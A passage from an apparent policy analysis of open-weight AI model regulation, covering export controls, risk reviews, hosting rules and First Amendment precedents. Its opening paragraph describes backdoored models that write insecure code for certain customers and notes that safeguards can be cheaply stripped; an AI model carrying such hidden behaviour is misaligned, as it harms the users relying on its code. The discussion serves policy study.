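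Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry, because running a model offline doesn't remove it. A model trained to write subtly insecure code for certain customers would do so on any machine. Defenders of open models reply that outsiders can study the weights, which they can't do with a closed model. That helps only if somebody knows what to look for, and nobody can yet reliably detect hidden behaviour from a model's weights.

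Evidence about Chinese models' cyber abilities has changed quickly. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators found Kimi K3 well below other frontier models. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months is only slightly less than six, and the report came from a competitor, but such a short lag supports their underlying point. The committees add that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove the model's safeguards.

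The committees also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that criminals use such models, but weaker evidence for restricting downloads, because an attacker could have used the same model through a hosted service.

### Khawam on where export controls work

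In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can reduce these risks only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The most obvious chokepoints are the chips used for training, the unpublished weights and the decision to upload them. The US government can act on all three when the developer is American, but mainly on the chips when the developer is Chinese.

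One reply is that such controls can only cause delay. According to an essay in Just Security, although they cause real difficulties in areas such as chipmaking equipment, they can't determine who leads in AI when innovation spreads through open releases and fine-tuning communities around the world. Khawam's position still holds if the purpose is to give defenders time, since a hospital with four extra months to fix its software benefits even if China later catches up.

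Another Just Security essay objects to any export controls on open models, because the controls would leak and damage American influence. It proposes assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable way to release it. Someone would still have to decide before the upload, but the decision would depend on what the model can do rather than who might download it. The proposal has the same geographical limit, since an American assessor can't choose how Moonshot releases a model.

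### The same review for open and closed models

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US government's risk reviews should include open-weight models, and that any model that fails should be banned. The usual objection is that reviewing open models is pointless because anyone can strip their safeguards. The article answers that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation, and nobody treats this as a reason to exempt closed models from review.

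The comparison is only partly right, because only a closed developer can supervise its customers' fine-tuning. But a good review could test a version of the model with the safeguards removed, to judge whether its underlying abilities would be acceptable if anyone could use them. Some open models would pass easily, and a developer whose model failed could still sell access to it.

Enforcement is the bigger difficulty. The article acknowledges this by quoting the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate American users. Tom's Hardware likewise described a ban on Chinese models as nearly impossible to enforce. A ban would surely fail to stop attackers, but legitimate users include hospitals, banks and software companies, which mostly obey the law and whose accidents a review might prevent. Whether a ban is worthwhile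 therefore depends on whether the main concern is carelessness by companies or deliberate attacks by criminals.

A mandatory review would also put American publishers at a disadvantage unless it covered foreign models too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily. He also said the administration seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. If so, the administration is unlikely to start by restricting Nvidia and Reflection.

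### Where restricted users go

Opponents of restrictions also predict that people will switch to models the government likes even less. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, cite Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and a release by the Japanese laboratory Sakana as responses to Commerce's June order against Anthropic. Companies that have lost access to a hosted model overnight also have good reason to choose a model they can keep a copy of.

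That example concerns a restriction on American closed models. Restricting Chinese open models would instead push users towards American companies, if those companies had comparable products. The House committees admit that the United States lacks an open model with the performance and price buyers want. Reflection's Beam and Meta's Muse Glimmer have narrowed the gap since the summer, but in October the three most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

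The order that the White House considered could also have shifted some use of Chinese models from supervised to unsupervised settings. Airbnb says that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American service providers. If those providers became liable for every breach, some would drop the models, and their customers could download the same weights and run them privately. Supporters could answer that many small customers wouldn't bother to buy servers and would switch to an American model. This seems likely for a model the size of Kimi K3, but much less likely for one that fits on a desktop computer.

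### Conduct and hosting companies as targets

Some of the letter's signatories would rather see the law punish harmful acts than restrict tools, and call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Existing criminal law already works this way and doesn't restrict hobbyists or researchers. But prosecutors act only after the harm, and only if they can find the offender, who in the Korean case may be in another country. This may be tolerable for bank fraud but isn't for an engineered pathogen, which is why advocates of controls before release so often use the pathogen example.

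Closed developers can also protect themselves from distillation. In October 2026 Anthropic reported new defences, including a detection system with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. It said these had cut the amount of reasoning text others could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. Zhou reports that Sacks saw such defences as a reason for the government to hold back. The defences may slow the next Chinese model but don't affect existing ones, and Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected companies.

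Hosting companies are easier to regulate than users because they are few, have known addresses and keep records. A rule could require them to check the identity of heavy users or watch for hacking attempts, wherever the model was developed. This would cover the largest open models reasonably well, since few people can run them at home. It would not cover smaller models on private machines, which become more capable every year.

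### Whether publishing weights is speech

A law requiring American developers to get a licence before publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from speaking until an official approves.

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that his source code, the human-readable form of the program, was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the court never issued a new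 ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but didn't decide whether the export rules were lawful.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that even machine-readable code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted what the program did. Such a restriction must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

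These cases don't fit weights well. Bernstein wrote his program for other people to read, while a training process produces weights automatically and nobody can read them as a text, so they look more like a machine part. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and other researchers study and alter them to learn how models work. A court might also find publishing weights expressive without deciding that the weights themselves are speech. No appeals court has settled the question.

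Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. This is sensible because the protections would take some time and effort, but a scheme without them could collapse just when the government needs it if weights turn out to be speech.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out the basic protections a licensing scheme must include. The censor must quickly either approve the film or go to court and prove that it may be banned. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief. In other cases the Court has required clear criteria, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. For weights, this could mean a published list of dangerous abilities, a few weeks for testing, and a judge's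 approval for any longer delay. Commerce's June order to Anthropic, which came with 90 minutes' notice and no published criteria, would not meet these requirements.

The drawback of these protections is that, to win in court, the government would have to explain how a model helps to make a weapon, perhaps using classified evidence, and the judge would have to assess it within weeks. The government would also have to show that the restraint achieves something, which is difficult if a model with the same abilities is already on a Chinese website.

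Restrictions on foreign weights raise a different First Amendment question, because Americans have a right to receive what a company in Beijing publishes even though the company has no First Amendment rights abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from overseas. In reply, the government would probably cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Court upheld a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned. The Court relied on the danger that China would collect data on the app's 170 million American users. A model running offline on someone's own computer sends no data to its developer, so the government would need another reason for banning the download.
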